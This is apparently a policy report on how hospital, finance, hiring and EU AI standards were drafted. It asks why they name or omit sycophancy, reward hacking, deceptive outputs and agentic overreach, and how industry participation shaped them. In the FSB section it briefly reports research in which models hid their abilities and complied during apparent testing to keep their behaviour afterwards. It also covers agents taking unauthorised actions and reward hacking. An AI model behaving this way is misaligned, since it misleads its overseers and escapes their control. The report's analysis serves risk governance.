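The convening body, which organises the work and publishes the result, usually decides whom to invite and what question they will address. This gives it a lot of influence before drafting begins.

A hospital standard could leave out sycophancy for several reasons. A researcher who has measured it might attend the first meeting, but she is unlikely to mention it if the convener asks which privacy rules hospitals find hardest to follow. Even if nobody at the meeting has heard of it, the text the group starts from could include it. A drafter might then merge it into a sentence about overreliance, or the group might cut it because members can't agree on a test. Someone could ask the group to restore it during the comment period, but would have to persuade people who had already settled on a text.

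Standards bodies sometimes add or remove material late in the process. NIST cut passages on specification gaming and deceptive outputs that had appeared in a published draft, and the FSB added its wording about agents and unexpected goals after a consultation. Outsiders can see these changes because both bodies published drafts. If a risk drops out at the invitation or drafting stage, outsiders usually have no earlier version to compare.

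### The hospital guidance

In September 2024, a year before it published its guidance, the Joint Commission brought together representatives of groups from across the healthcare industry to help identify themes. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI don't list the attendees or the themes they suggested.

The Joint Commission also asked the hospitals and health systems it accredits what they would find useful in AI guidance. The survey included outpatient clinics and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. The published account does not include the number of responses or the questions.

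Asking what guidance would help is a sensible way to write something hospitals will use, but it can miss ways the tools might fail. A compliance manager who got this survey would probably mention consent forms, vendor contracts and staff training, because she handles those. She would mention sycophancy only if she had noticed it, and users have little reason to notice it when a tool agrees with them.

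The Joint Commission reviewed four named frameworks:

- the Coalition for Health AI's own framework;
- the National Academy of Medicine's principles for an AI code of conduct;
- the NIST AI Risk Management Framework;
- the report of a bipartisan House task force on AI.

CHAI had meanwhile spent three years adapting general AI frameworks into practices for healthcare, with the help of hospitals, technology companies, start-ups and patient advocacy groups. General frameworks therefore influenced the guidance both through the Joint Commission's reading and through CHAI's earlier work. NIST's framework names none of the four failures, so they would have reached the guidance only if they came from another text or a participant.

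The two organisations don't name the individual drafters or explain how they settled disagreements. After publishing the guidance, they invited feedback from healthcare organisations, which they planned to use in the playbooks and then the certification. The invitation didn't mention patients. A hospital that spotted a missing risk in September 2025 could still have influenced the later documents.

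CHAI's size makes its membership hard to interpret. When the partnership began in June 2025, the Joint Commission said CHAI had 3,000 member organisations, including academic medical centres, rural health systems, technology companies, government experts and patient advocates. But a technology company with a policy department counts as one member, as does a patient group with two employees, and the announcement doesn't break the total down by type. It also gives no figures for membership fees or CHAI's funding.

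Critics of CHAI, including the Trump administration, consider it industry-heavy. CHAI describes itself as a group that clinicians started to build the broadest possible consensus, with membership open to anyone. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a small patient group can join but may have no one to send to meetings.

According to the published account, patients were represented only through advocacy groups. The account doesn't mention nurses' unions or alignment researchers, although either could have attended the September meeting. The time needed to take part varied by stage. A hospital could answer a survey in an afternoon, but anyone who wanted to shape CHAI's practices would have had to follow its work for much longer.

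### The finance framework with 230 control objectives

The participants in the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework are better documented. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a public-private partnership led by two existing bodies, developed the framework.

The private body is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-led nonprofit with more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. Its chair is Deborah Guild of the bank PNC, and its vice chair is Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association. A Treasury official leads the public body, a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations, including the Federal Reserve Board. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition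 of financial institutions and trade associations, is credited as co-author.

Regulators therefore had a formal role in this process, while the published account of the hospital guidance doesn't show that the FDA had one. It is unclear how much the regulators used that role, because neither the Treasury nor American Banker says which objectives they proposed or changed.

The figure of 108 institutions comes from *The AI Governance Debt*, a page advertising a white paper by the software company Persistent, which says that 108 financial institutions shaped the framework. *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by KPMG, a consultancy that contributed to the framework, refers instead to more than 100 "financial entities", from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, insurers and trade associations. A second KPMG page, *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute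 FS AI RMF*, adds expert advisors to the list, so some of the 108 may not be financial institutions. "Shaped" could also mean anything from writing 20 objectives to joining a single call.

The brief came from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, which wanted common terms and practical tools because inconsistent vocabulary and uneven risk management were making AI harder to govern. It also wanted speed, and its chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said in the department's announcement that the resources would help institutions "move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". A group with this brief has more reason to define risks that banks already discuss than to look for ones they don't, though the brief allows both.

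The influence of the starting text is clearest here, because the drafters kept NIST's structure. As KPMG explains, each of NIST's four functions contains categories, which contain sub-categories, and the framework's own control objectives sit underneath, usually three to five to a sub-category. For example:

1. Function: Govern.
2. Category: establishing key policies and processes.
3. Sub-category: legal and regulatory compliance.
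4. Control objective: the organisation identifies the laws and contracts that apply to its AI and builds them into its procedures.

The drafters also matched each objective with one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI and with a statement of the risk it addresses. Someone who wanted to add reward hacking would have needed a sub-category for it, and could have used NIST's recommendation to check whether a system achieves its intended purposes, with "valid and reliable" as the characteristic. Reward hacking would therefore have fit the structure, but no heading would have reminded anyone of it.

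Besides NIST, KPMG lists the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the 2011 bank guidance on models and Singapore's guidelines among the references. It also notes that the framework does not cover every risk.

After the Treasury announced the project, American Banker quoted three outside observers, all from companies that sell security products or services. They asked for help with vendors, checks on data, protection against prompt injection, and automatic circuit breakers for agents that cross set limits. The circuit breakers would help with agentic overreach. Nobody in the article asked about an assistant that agrees with its user, which isn't surprising, since this isn't a security problem.

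None of these accounts mentions a consumer organisation, a trade union or an alignment research group among the participants, and the Treasury's announcement doesn't describe a public comment period. A consumer charity that spent ten minutes on each of the framework's 230 objectives would need about 38 hours to read them once. It would then have to read the reference guide, which gives five sample controls for every objective. KPMG could treat its time as an investment, because it now sells services to firms that adopt the framework.

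Other organizations can use a finished framework as a starting point for their own texts. The Cyber Risk Institute has asked the FSB to cite this framework alongside NIST's in the appendix to the FSB's guidance.

### New York City's hiring rules

The New York City Council put bias on the list before the department drafted a rule. Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit" that must test for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity but may also test for other things.

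The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to turn the statute into rules. It published a proposal in September 2022, held a hearing in November, published a second version in December, held another hearing in January 2023 and adopted the final rule that April. Developers of hiring tools, employers, law firms and advocacy groups took part. The department said it held the second hearing because it had received so many comments.

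Several things changed along the way:

- Auditors: the first version only barred people who had been involved in using or developing the tool. The second also excluded anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- Scores: the first version compared the average scores of different groups. The second compared the share of each group that scored above the median.
- Scope: the final rule dropped a technical condition about how developers refine a model, so that the law covered more kinds of software.
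- Missing data: the final rule made employers publish the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

The change to scores was an improvement. Suppose five women score 40, 40, 40, 40 and 100, and five men score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. Both groups average 52 because one woman's high score offsets the other four's low scores, so the first version would have given a perfect ratio of 1.0. The median of all ten scores is 50.5. Four of the five men score above it but only one of the five women does, which gives the women a ratio of 0.25.

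Comments had less effect on how heavily a decision must rely on a tool before the law applies. Civil liberties groups wanted the rule to cover more tools that only inform a decision, but the department kept its narrow definition.

All these changes were about how to measure bias and in which tools. A commenter could have proposed checking whether a tool picks good accountants, and the words "not limited to" gave the department some freedom to add tests, but that check would have been hard to describe as part of a bias audit. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, even though these are closer to the law's purpose.

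Commenting took time but no money, which makes this the most open of the American processes here. Applicants were still at a disadvantage because, before the law required employers to give notice, people rejected by a tool often couldn't know that one had been used, and so had no reason to attend a hearing about it.

### Counting the European committee

A committee called JTC 21 writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021, and their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. The committee's standards cover high-risk AI in general, so they will apply to hiring tools and to many medical devices. Its choices are unusually important because AI systems that follow such standards can be presumed to conform to the Act's requirements.

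Three counts, or near-counts, of its members have appeared.

| Who counted | When | People | Method | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group | January 2025 | 143 | LinkedIn profiles and other online material | 55%, including consultancies |
| European Commission | January 2025 | More than 200 | List of registered members | A majority, with no figure |
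| The committee's inclusiveness task group | From March 2025 | Not published | Questionnaire to members | Less than half, by implication |

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) has the most detail. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whose colleagues had named them in posts or whose conference profiles mentioned the committee. The group found 54 people from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among them.

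The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership, but sees no reason to suspect that some kinds of member report themselves more than others. That seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little. The missing members could also change the result. If the committee had 200 experts, industry and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions more than 300 experts, which would widen the range.

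The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry supplied most participants in standard-setting. It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards and said civil society was better represented than in other safety rules. It had no official figures.

A year later the European Commission gave a seemingly opposite account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Citing the task group's questionnaire, the Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It gave no response rate or breakdown, and the results are on an internal platform.

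The two counts may not conflict, because much depends on who was classed as "independents". Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry, on the grounds that nobody knows who pays them, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". In the campaign group's sample, 65 of the 143 people (45%) came from neither corporations nor consultancies. Adding seven of the 24 consultants to that group would make it a slim majority. Nobody outside the committee can check whether this explains the difference.

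The committee's secretariat didn't answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC sent the Ombudsman a statement, which the Commission attached to its reply. The statement doesn't include a count of participants. It cites a rule that working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work, and describes efforts beyond what is customary to inform outsiders, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter had just over 100 in July 2024, according to CEN and CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024).

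Confidentiality also makes it hard to trace how a risk got onto the list or was left off. Participants agree not to reveal other participants' identities or employers when they use information from meetings. If a member had proposed a passage on reward hacking and a vendor's employee had objected, the public record would show neither the proposal nor the objection. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

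### Starting texts, drafting and votes in Europe

International standards were the obvious starting point for the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled ones from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. Of seven international texts with a listed editor, six had one from a corporation.

In ISO/IEC 42001, one of these texts, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The difference affects which failures look important. Suppose a bank's assistant agrees with customers who want unsuitable loans. The risk to the customers is obvious from the start, but the risk to the bank may look small until the defaults begin, because the customers are satisfied and the bank earns interest.

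The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements, and the committee wrote its own. A member told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies had pushed hard for the international one. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

The committee also had a project that could have listed failures directly. Its working group on risk management had received contributions toward a risk catalogue, but set them aside to finish the main standard sooner. At the time, the group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of that standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that work on the catalogue would start in 2026, but doesn't specify which risks the contributions covered.

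Few people write the standards. One officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five did the writing. This is one anonymous estimate, but it fits what others described. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start.

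Members of a working group speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations cast the votes, and committees in their home countries set their positions. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert recalled people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to share a line manager. Kroet (2025), citing the same investigation in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, writes that business interests hold 56% of the seats on the national AI committee in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands.

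Most of this testimony comes from critics of the process, several of them anonymous. The leadership of the working groups is more mixed than their accounts suggest. An organisation for small businesses convenes the group writing the risk management and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness task group.

### What it costs to take part in Europe

The committee includes representatives of consumers and workers, as well as some people who work on AI safety. About 200 people registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC's newsletter lists groups for consumers, trade unions, small businesses, children's rights and equality bodies, but no organisation for patients. Staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing risks from advanced AI, attended as members of national delegations.

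EU law entitles four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but they have no vote. The EU pays part of their costs. The consumer body receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI, and the trade union body, ETUC, receives €366,000. At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC described its right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but of limited force.

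It also pointed out that it doesn't have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies, which do have votes. Assuming one expert costs €90,000 a year, 34 would cost about €3.1 million, which is a large sum for a charity or a union and more than eight times ETUC's grant.

Taking part in standards work requires time as well as money. An expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that following the meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and many national bodies charge for membership. In Belgium, consumer, social and environmental groups wrote to the economy minister asking for the barrier to be lifted, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024). The workload is heavy even for people who can afford to take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation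 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the committee issued a paper with tips on managing stress in March 2025.

An alignment researcher would face these costs as much as a union would. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes most participation in standards work to large multinationals that can maintain teams of experienced experts, while academics, charities and small firms struggle to keep up. A researcher who wanted a European standard to include a paired test for sycophancy might write the clause in a few days, then have to defend it in meetings for two years.

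Commenting is much cheaper. When a draft reaches the public enquiry, anyone in a member country can respond through the national standards body without joining it. But in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary measure to speed up the delayed AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive result, they can publish without a final vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said the committee would then address the comments in the next version. In New York, comments on the first proposal changed the method of calculation before the rule took effect. Under the European fast track, someone who pointed out a missing failure mode during the enquiry might have to wait for the next version to see it added.

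## What did respondents ask the Financial Stability Board to add, and what changed?

In June 2026, the FSB asked whether its draft guidance on AI had missed any risks. None of the four organisations whose answers this section compares suggested sycophancy. The draft already described the other three failures. Respondents asked for many other changes, and at least one request matches a change in the final report. A trade association objected to the advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and the FSB dropped that advice.

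### What the June draft already contained

The FSB published the draft on June 10 and accepted comments until July 22. It asked seven questions. The first was whether respondents agreed with the benefits and risks in the draft, and whether any substantive ones were missing. The last was whether the glossary's definitions were clear and "aligned with industry sound practices". Someone who wanted to add a term from alignment research could have answered either question, but the first suited this better because a new risk doesn't have to match what firms already do.

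The FSB put overreach at the top of its list of agent risks, warning of "illegal, unethical, or unauthorised actions" taken without human approval. It said agents can change their objectives as they learn from their surroundings, and that goal misalignment and reward hacking might lead an agent to make a wrong decision. According to its footnote, reward hacking is common in systems trained on human feedback and can also arise in agents. The FSB had included reward hacking before the consultation opened.

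The list includes the risk that agents may take malicious actions, "such as spreading disinformation, to achieve their goals". Such disinformation fits the definition of a deceptive output, so the draft's risk chapter does mention that failure briefly, although the summary of its 12 practices covers it only indirectly. But the passage is about harm to outsiders and doesn't describe an agent that misreports its work to its own supervisor.

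Two passages come close to covering sycophancy. One describes how over-reliance and automation bias can weaken human oversight. The other describes the risk that customer-facing tools may recommend unsuitable products, particularly if their data is incomplete, outdated or badly calibrated. But even with perfect data, a robo-adviser could recommend an unsuitable fund because the customer said she liked it.

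### Who responded

The FSB (2026) lists 123 responses. In the counts below, each respondent belongs to one class, based on what it does. An association counts as a trade body if its members are mainly businesses, whatever their industry. The class for vendors and consultancies also includes any organisation that didn't clearly fit another class.

| Class | Responses | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
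| Financial firms and trade bodies | 51 | 41% | JPMorgan Chase, UBS, American Bankers Association |
| Vendors and consultancies | 45 | 37% | AIUC, Bloomberg, Moorhouse |
| Individuals | 17 | 14% | People listed as independent respondents |
| Consumer, civil society and academic groups | 6 | 5% | Better Markets, Finance Watch, AI Standards Lab |
| Public bodies | 4 | 3% | Bank of Russia, Financial Sector Conduct Authority |

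The first class consists of 32 associations and 19 firms, including exchanges and payment companies. Some respondents were hard to place. The International Capital Market Association has more than 630 members, including central banks, but ICMA (2026) calls itself a trade association and most of the member types it lists are businesses. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion counts as a public body because its members are central banks and regulators. The Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment represents Indian fintech lenders, although its name suggests a consumer group. The Universal Owners Council is in the civil society class only because of its name.

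Businesses and their associations sent 96 of the 123 responses, or 78%, and reclassifying a few respondents would still leave them with a large majority. Better Markets, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, complained in its response that such consultations draw "overwhelmingly from the regulated industry and its vendors", and the count supports that complaint.

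The number of responses is only a rough guide to influence. A large bank can respond in its own name and through several trade bodies, and a person listed as independent may work for a vendor. The total may also be too low, because respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their comments.

The comparison below uses four detailed responses. The Global Financial Markets Association represents the first class, AIUC represents the vendors, and the AI Standards Lab and Better Markets represent civil society. A few narrower points come from the Cyber Risk Institute, the consultancy Moorhouse and an individual. The comparison leaves out Finance Watch, the public bodies and every individual bank, so it would miss a request for a sycophancy test from JPMorgan Chase or UBS, for example.

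### What the trade bodies wanted

According to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*, the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance generally supported the FSB's non-prescriptive approach. They also suggested changes to definitions, case studies and some of the practices.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, took a similar position. It wanted the final text to remain principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. In particular, it wanted the FSB to present lists and case studies as examples. The draft mentioned dedicated tools for keeping an inventory of AI systems and named several cybersecurity frameworks, and GFMA was concerned that supervisors would start to expect firms to use them.

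A good argument for this is that detailed advice about agents can become outdated quickly, and a bank may have a better way to keep an inventory than the one in a case study. But firms can ignore an example more easily than an expectation. A bank that had never checked its agents for reward hacking could point out that the FSB had only described a possibility. The draft was already a set of voluntary options, so GFMA was mainly defending text it liked.

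GFMA also asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. For low-risk internal tools, it suggested that automated alerts, independent tests or comparisons with other models might work better than a manual review that adds nothing. It argued that firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, rather than by whether a review step exists. Many sector standards apply a less demanding test. A bank where staff approve every AI summary without reading the original would fail GFMA's test, even though it has a review step.

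Some of GFMA's requests would have added work for firms. It wanted the final report to cover continuous monitoring of agents in use, because their effective capabilities may change after approval. A bank that checked its rebalancing agent only before launch might not notice if the agent later gained access to a new trading tool. Such monitoring would help against overreach, although GFMA described it as a general control.

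GFMA asked the FSB to recognise another risk, which is that inconsistent rules across countries make AI harder for global firms to manage. It also wanted more attention to how little banks can learn about the models they buy, and suggested that vendors provide system cards, certifications and prompt notice of material changes. A system card could include a model's rate of sycophancy, and notice of a change could prompt a bank to retest, but GFMA didn't specifically ask for either. Its examples of AI incidents that need common definitions were model drift, which is a change in performance, and data poisoning and prompt injection, which are attacks.

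The Cyber Risk Institute proposed an AI bill of materials, which would list the models, data sources and other components inside a product. The Institute presented this mainly as a way to find vulnerabilities. A bank could also use the list to see which underlying model its vendor uses, and so which public test results apply.

### Vendors and an individual

The consultancy Moorhouse agreed the draft captured the core benefits and said they matched how financial institutions already use AI. AIUC, the company behind a private standard for AI agents, told the FSB it found no missing top-level risk category.

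That answer is reasonable, because the FSB's categories are so broad that "erroneous actions" can include almost any bad decision by an agent. But a failure can fit within a category without anyone describing it. A bank that reads about unsuitable recommendations won't necessarily think to check whether its assistant changes its advice when a customer expresses a preference.

AIUC also asked for a common way to classify incidents and near misses. It suggested six failure modes:

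- technical failure;
- control failure;
- misuse;
- unauthorised action;
- erroneous action;
- inadequate escalation.

Overreach has its own entry, which would let supervisors count such incidents across firms, but the other three failures have none. If an assistant played down an annuity's charges because a broker had called them low, the bank would probably record this as a technical failure. Nobody could later search the records for sycophancy, even if hundreds of firms had reported the same pattern.

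AIUC's best point was about displayed reasoning. The draft suggested logging a model's stated reasoning as documentation, tracing an agent's full reasoning path, and recording its reasoning for each decision it makes alone. But an annex to the draft acknowledged that displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps a model used. AIUC asked the FSB to resolve this conflict by relying on records of the material an agent retrieved, the tools it called, the permissions it used, and the approvals people gave.

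This change would help with deceptive outputs because an agent doesn't write its own tool records, whereas its stated reasoning could repeat a false claim about its work.

The individual, listed as Stephen T, wanted firms to test the switches that shut down a model, much as they test their disaster recovery plans. He cited a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. About 34% named shutdown procedures as the AI risk area where their institution was least prepared, and about 38% named reporting an AI failure to regulators. A tested switch would limit the damage from an overreaching agent, but only if someone had noticed the problem.

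### What the civil society groups wanted

The AI Standards Lab listed seven risks that it thought the draft had missed or only partly covered. These included the manipulation of customers, the loss of staff skills, and a faulty model update that reaches hundreds of institutions at once. The Lab cited research for each and proposed a remedy for most.

The Lab's concerns about manipulation included personalised persuasion and trading apps designed to keep people using them. It cited an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the other person, such as age, education and political affiliation. Banks know far more than that about their customers.

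Persuasion and sycophancy work in opposite directions. Suppose a customer saving for retirement in 30 years wants to keep everything in cash. A manipulative assistant might talk her into a fund with high fees. A sycophantic one would tell her that cash is a fine choice, even though inflation could greatly reduce its value. A bank that monitored its assistant for pressure on customers would catch the manipulation but probably not the sycophancy. The two can also occur together, because flattery can keep a customer using an app.

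The Lab's point about testing comes closer to one of the four failures. It argued that the FSB had assumed an AI system will behave in use as it did in tests. It cited one study in which models covertly pursued goals while hiding what they could do, and another in which models complied during apparent testing so that they could keep their behaviour afterwards. A model that hides its abilities gives its testers a false belief that helps it pursue its goals. This is a deceptive output, and the Lab was the only one of the four organisations to raise a clear case.

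The Lab also criticised the first of the 12 practices, which says that boards should align AI with the firm's business model, risk appetite and strategy. It said this would let a bank take as much risk as its top managers found acceptable, and proposed adding "applicable regulatory constraints" to the sentence. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the FSB had written elsewhere in the draft that firms must still obey local law, but a board member who read only the list of practices would not see that.

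Better Markets focused on harms to people outside the firm, because a bank has less reason to prevent those. It raised discrimination, unaffordable instant credit, and the risk that many firms with similar models will sell at the same time. One of its examples was a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in a 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's model used default rates at applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even if they had strong credit.

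Better Markets wanted a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle customers' money or make legally important decisions about consumers. A firm would have to justify letting such an agent act alone. Better Markets also wanted firms to reassess any AI system that showed behaviour "outside its documented scope". That describes overreach, although Better Markets was thinking partly of systems that turn out to have unexpected abilities.

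### Who raised each failure

The table covers the respondents' answers to the FSB's first four questions, which were about risks and practices.

| Failure | June draft | GFMA | AIUC | AI Standards Lab | Better Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not named | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised; closest point is customer manipulation | Not raised |
| Specification gaming | Named, as reward hacking | Not raised | Supported a related check | Closest point is pricing algorithms that collude | Closest point is agents that collude in simulations |
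| Deceptive output | Named in passing | Not raised | Closest point is unreliable displayed reasoning | Raised | Not raised |
| Agentic overreach | Named | Closest point is autonomous action | Raised | Closest point is limits on an agent's scope | Raised |

AIUC welcomed a related check already in the FSB's draft, which advised firms to assess whether an agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its objective. A brokerage that followed this advice would look at how its complaints agent had closed so many cases.

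The two points about collusion are borderline cases of specification gaming. The AI Standards Lab cited an experiment in which competing pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Each algorithm did well on its objective, and higher prices may be what the firm's owners wanted. The behavior would count as specification gaming if the designers had wanted the algorithm to earn profits by competing fairly. Neither the Lab nor Better Markets discussed collusion as specification gaming, because they were concerned about its effect on markets and customers.

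### What changed by October

The final report came out on October 15, 85 days after comments closed. It kept the same 12 subjects for its practices. DIGIT reported that the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks.

Those headings match many of the requests. AIUC had asked for more on agents and documentation, the Cyber Risk Institute for a list of components, and GFMA for more recognition of how little vendors disclose. But respondents had also disagreed, including on documentation. AIUC wanted firms to keep more evidence about their riskiest systems, while GFMA wanted detailed expectations presented as examples. The list of revisions includes "documentation" but doesn't show which of them had more success.

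Both the draft and the final report covered agentic overreach. The draft had already recommended human approval for some financial transactions, and the final report builds on this with risk-based triggers for approval. These triggers are compatible with GFMA's request that oversight depend on the risk. They are weaker than the presumption against full autonomy that Better Markets proposed, because a firm doesn't have to justify the autonomy it allows below the trigger.

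The change that most closely matches a request concerns the label "synthetic employees". GFMA accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but it wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight instead of using that label. In October the FSB replaced the label with its warning about how agents interpret "pre-defined goals".

GFMA's objection can explain the removal better than the replacement, because GFMA's response didn't mention agents that misinterpret their goals. The FSB's draft had already used the phrase "pre-defined goals" in its warning about unauthorised actions, and had listed goal misalignment and reward hacking directly below that warning. The new sentence could therefore be material from the draft that the FSB moved to a more prominent place.

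The AI Standards Lab proposed exact wording to add regulatory constraints to the first practice. In DIGIT's summary of the final version, the practice still refers to strategy, risk appetite and objectives, but not to regulatory constraints. The FSB seems to have declined the request, though the summary could have left out a short phrase.

DIGIT's short account of the revisions doesn't mention customer manipulation, sycophancy or the limits of testing. It reports that the FSB will keep monitoring AI and update the practices, but gives no timetable. Better Markets had asked for a review at least every 18 to 24 months.

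### Why a matching change doesn't prove influence

The FSB had 123 respondents, and if each made only ten requests, it received more than 1,200. Someone who started from the final report and looked for a comment matching a given change would therefore nearly always find one, including for changes the FSB had planned before it read any comments.

The comparison with employees was weak enough that the FSB might also have deleted it without GFMA's objection. And if several trade bodies made the same objection, the deletion wouldn't show which of them influenced the FSB.

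Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported a July 7 speech, given while the consultation was open, by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and chair of an FSB committee. Bowman wanted lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and was working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation. She also called for regulators to scale back requirements for smaller institutions, according to Randall (2026) in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*. GFMA asked for similar leniency toward low-risk tools. If the FSB had made the final text more lenient, the comments and Bowman's position would have explained the change equally well.

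The FSB's June draft already allowed simpler controls for small firms and low-risk uses, so anyone who read only the final report would wrongly credit GFMA with this provision.

The synthetic-employees change is good evidence that the FSB ended up agreeing with GFMA on that point, but weak evidence that GFMA persuaded it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the change had been an unusual request from a single respondent and had appeared in the final text in nearly the same words. It would be stronger still if the FSB had published its reasons for making the change.

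### What firms may have said before June

The FSB said in the draft that it had already drawn on input from financial institutions and their technology vendors. A footnote to the chapter on uses and risks mentions "engagements with external stakeholders". Neither statement includes a firm's name or a meeting date. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, said its perspective complemented the input from firms and vendors.

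The case studies probably came from these contacts, because they describe real projects in detail that would be hard to get without a firm's help, such as how many months a bank's engineers took to build a fraud agent. A firm that explained its successes to the FSB could also have said which risks it considered serious.

These conversations could have added failure modes to the list or kept them off it. A vendor might have argued in the spring that sycophancy was too minor to include, or a bank might have helped to get reward hacking into the draft by telling the FSB about an agent that gamed its target during a trial. It is impossible to tell from the published comments whether either happened, because they begin after the FSB had written its list.

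Early influence could make the later comments look harmless. GFMA wrote that it broadly agreed, as a trade body might if it had already persuaded the FSB to take a flexible approach and had little left to request. A trade body that had never spoken to the FSB but liked the draft would have written the same thing. Notes from the earlier meetings, or an internal draft that predated them, could show which happened.

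## Does industry participation explain the omissions?

Industry participation helps explain why sector standards require so few tests, but it is a poor predictor of which failures they name. Industry has a large role in finance standards, yet the finance documents name two of the four failures. New York's hiring law names none, although a city council wrote it. Older categories and existing law explain more of the pattern, though no single explanation fits all three sectors.

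### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Health | Finance | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants keep out risks that would cost them | Few failures named, because hospitals and vendors helped shape the guidance | Few failures named, because banks and vendors took part | More failures named, because legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules |
| Drafters inherit older categories | NIST's headings | NIST's headings, model risk and cybersecurity | The categories of discrimination law |
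| Bodies name only harms that existing law punishes | Privacy breaches and unsafe care | Unauthorised trades and unsuitable advice | Discrimination |
| Documents for deployers skip what only developers can fix | Overreach named, because hospitals control an agent's access | Overreach named, flawed training rewards left out | Overreach named, biased models left to vendors |
| The text predates the evidence | The 2026 playbooks name more than the 2025 guidance | The FSB names more in 2026 than FINRA did in 2025 | Colorado's 2026 act names more than New York's 2021 law |
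| Bodies prefer risks they can measure | Accuracy and bias | Accuracy and financial losses | Selection rates |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a vendor that would dislike a sycophancy test doesn't need to object to one if the drafters' starting text leaves sycophancy out. Comparing three sectors can show where an explanation fails, though it can't isolate a cause.

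### What would count as capture

The first explanation relies on the theory of regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, defines capture roughly as a process that consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, splits the definition into two parts: a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and industry influence that produced it. Capture requires both. A committee that leaves out sycophancy by oversight has not been captured, because industry didn't cause the omission. Nor is it capture when a vendor gets a useless test removed, because the public isn't harmed.

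To show that capture kept sycophancy out of the hospital guidance, someone would need evidence that the omission harms patients, that a participant acted to keep the subject out, and that the guidance would otherwise have included it. The drug-name experiment gives some support to the first claim, but the published account of the drafting contains no evidence for the other two.

Researchers have often accepted weak evidence of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney thought the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Later scholars repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer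 expected it. Similarly, a count of industry members on a standards committee shows how many had the opportunity to influence the text, but not how they used it.

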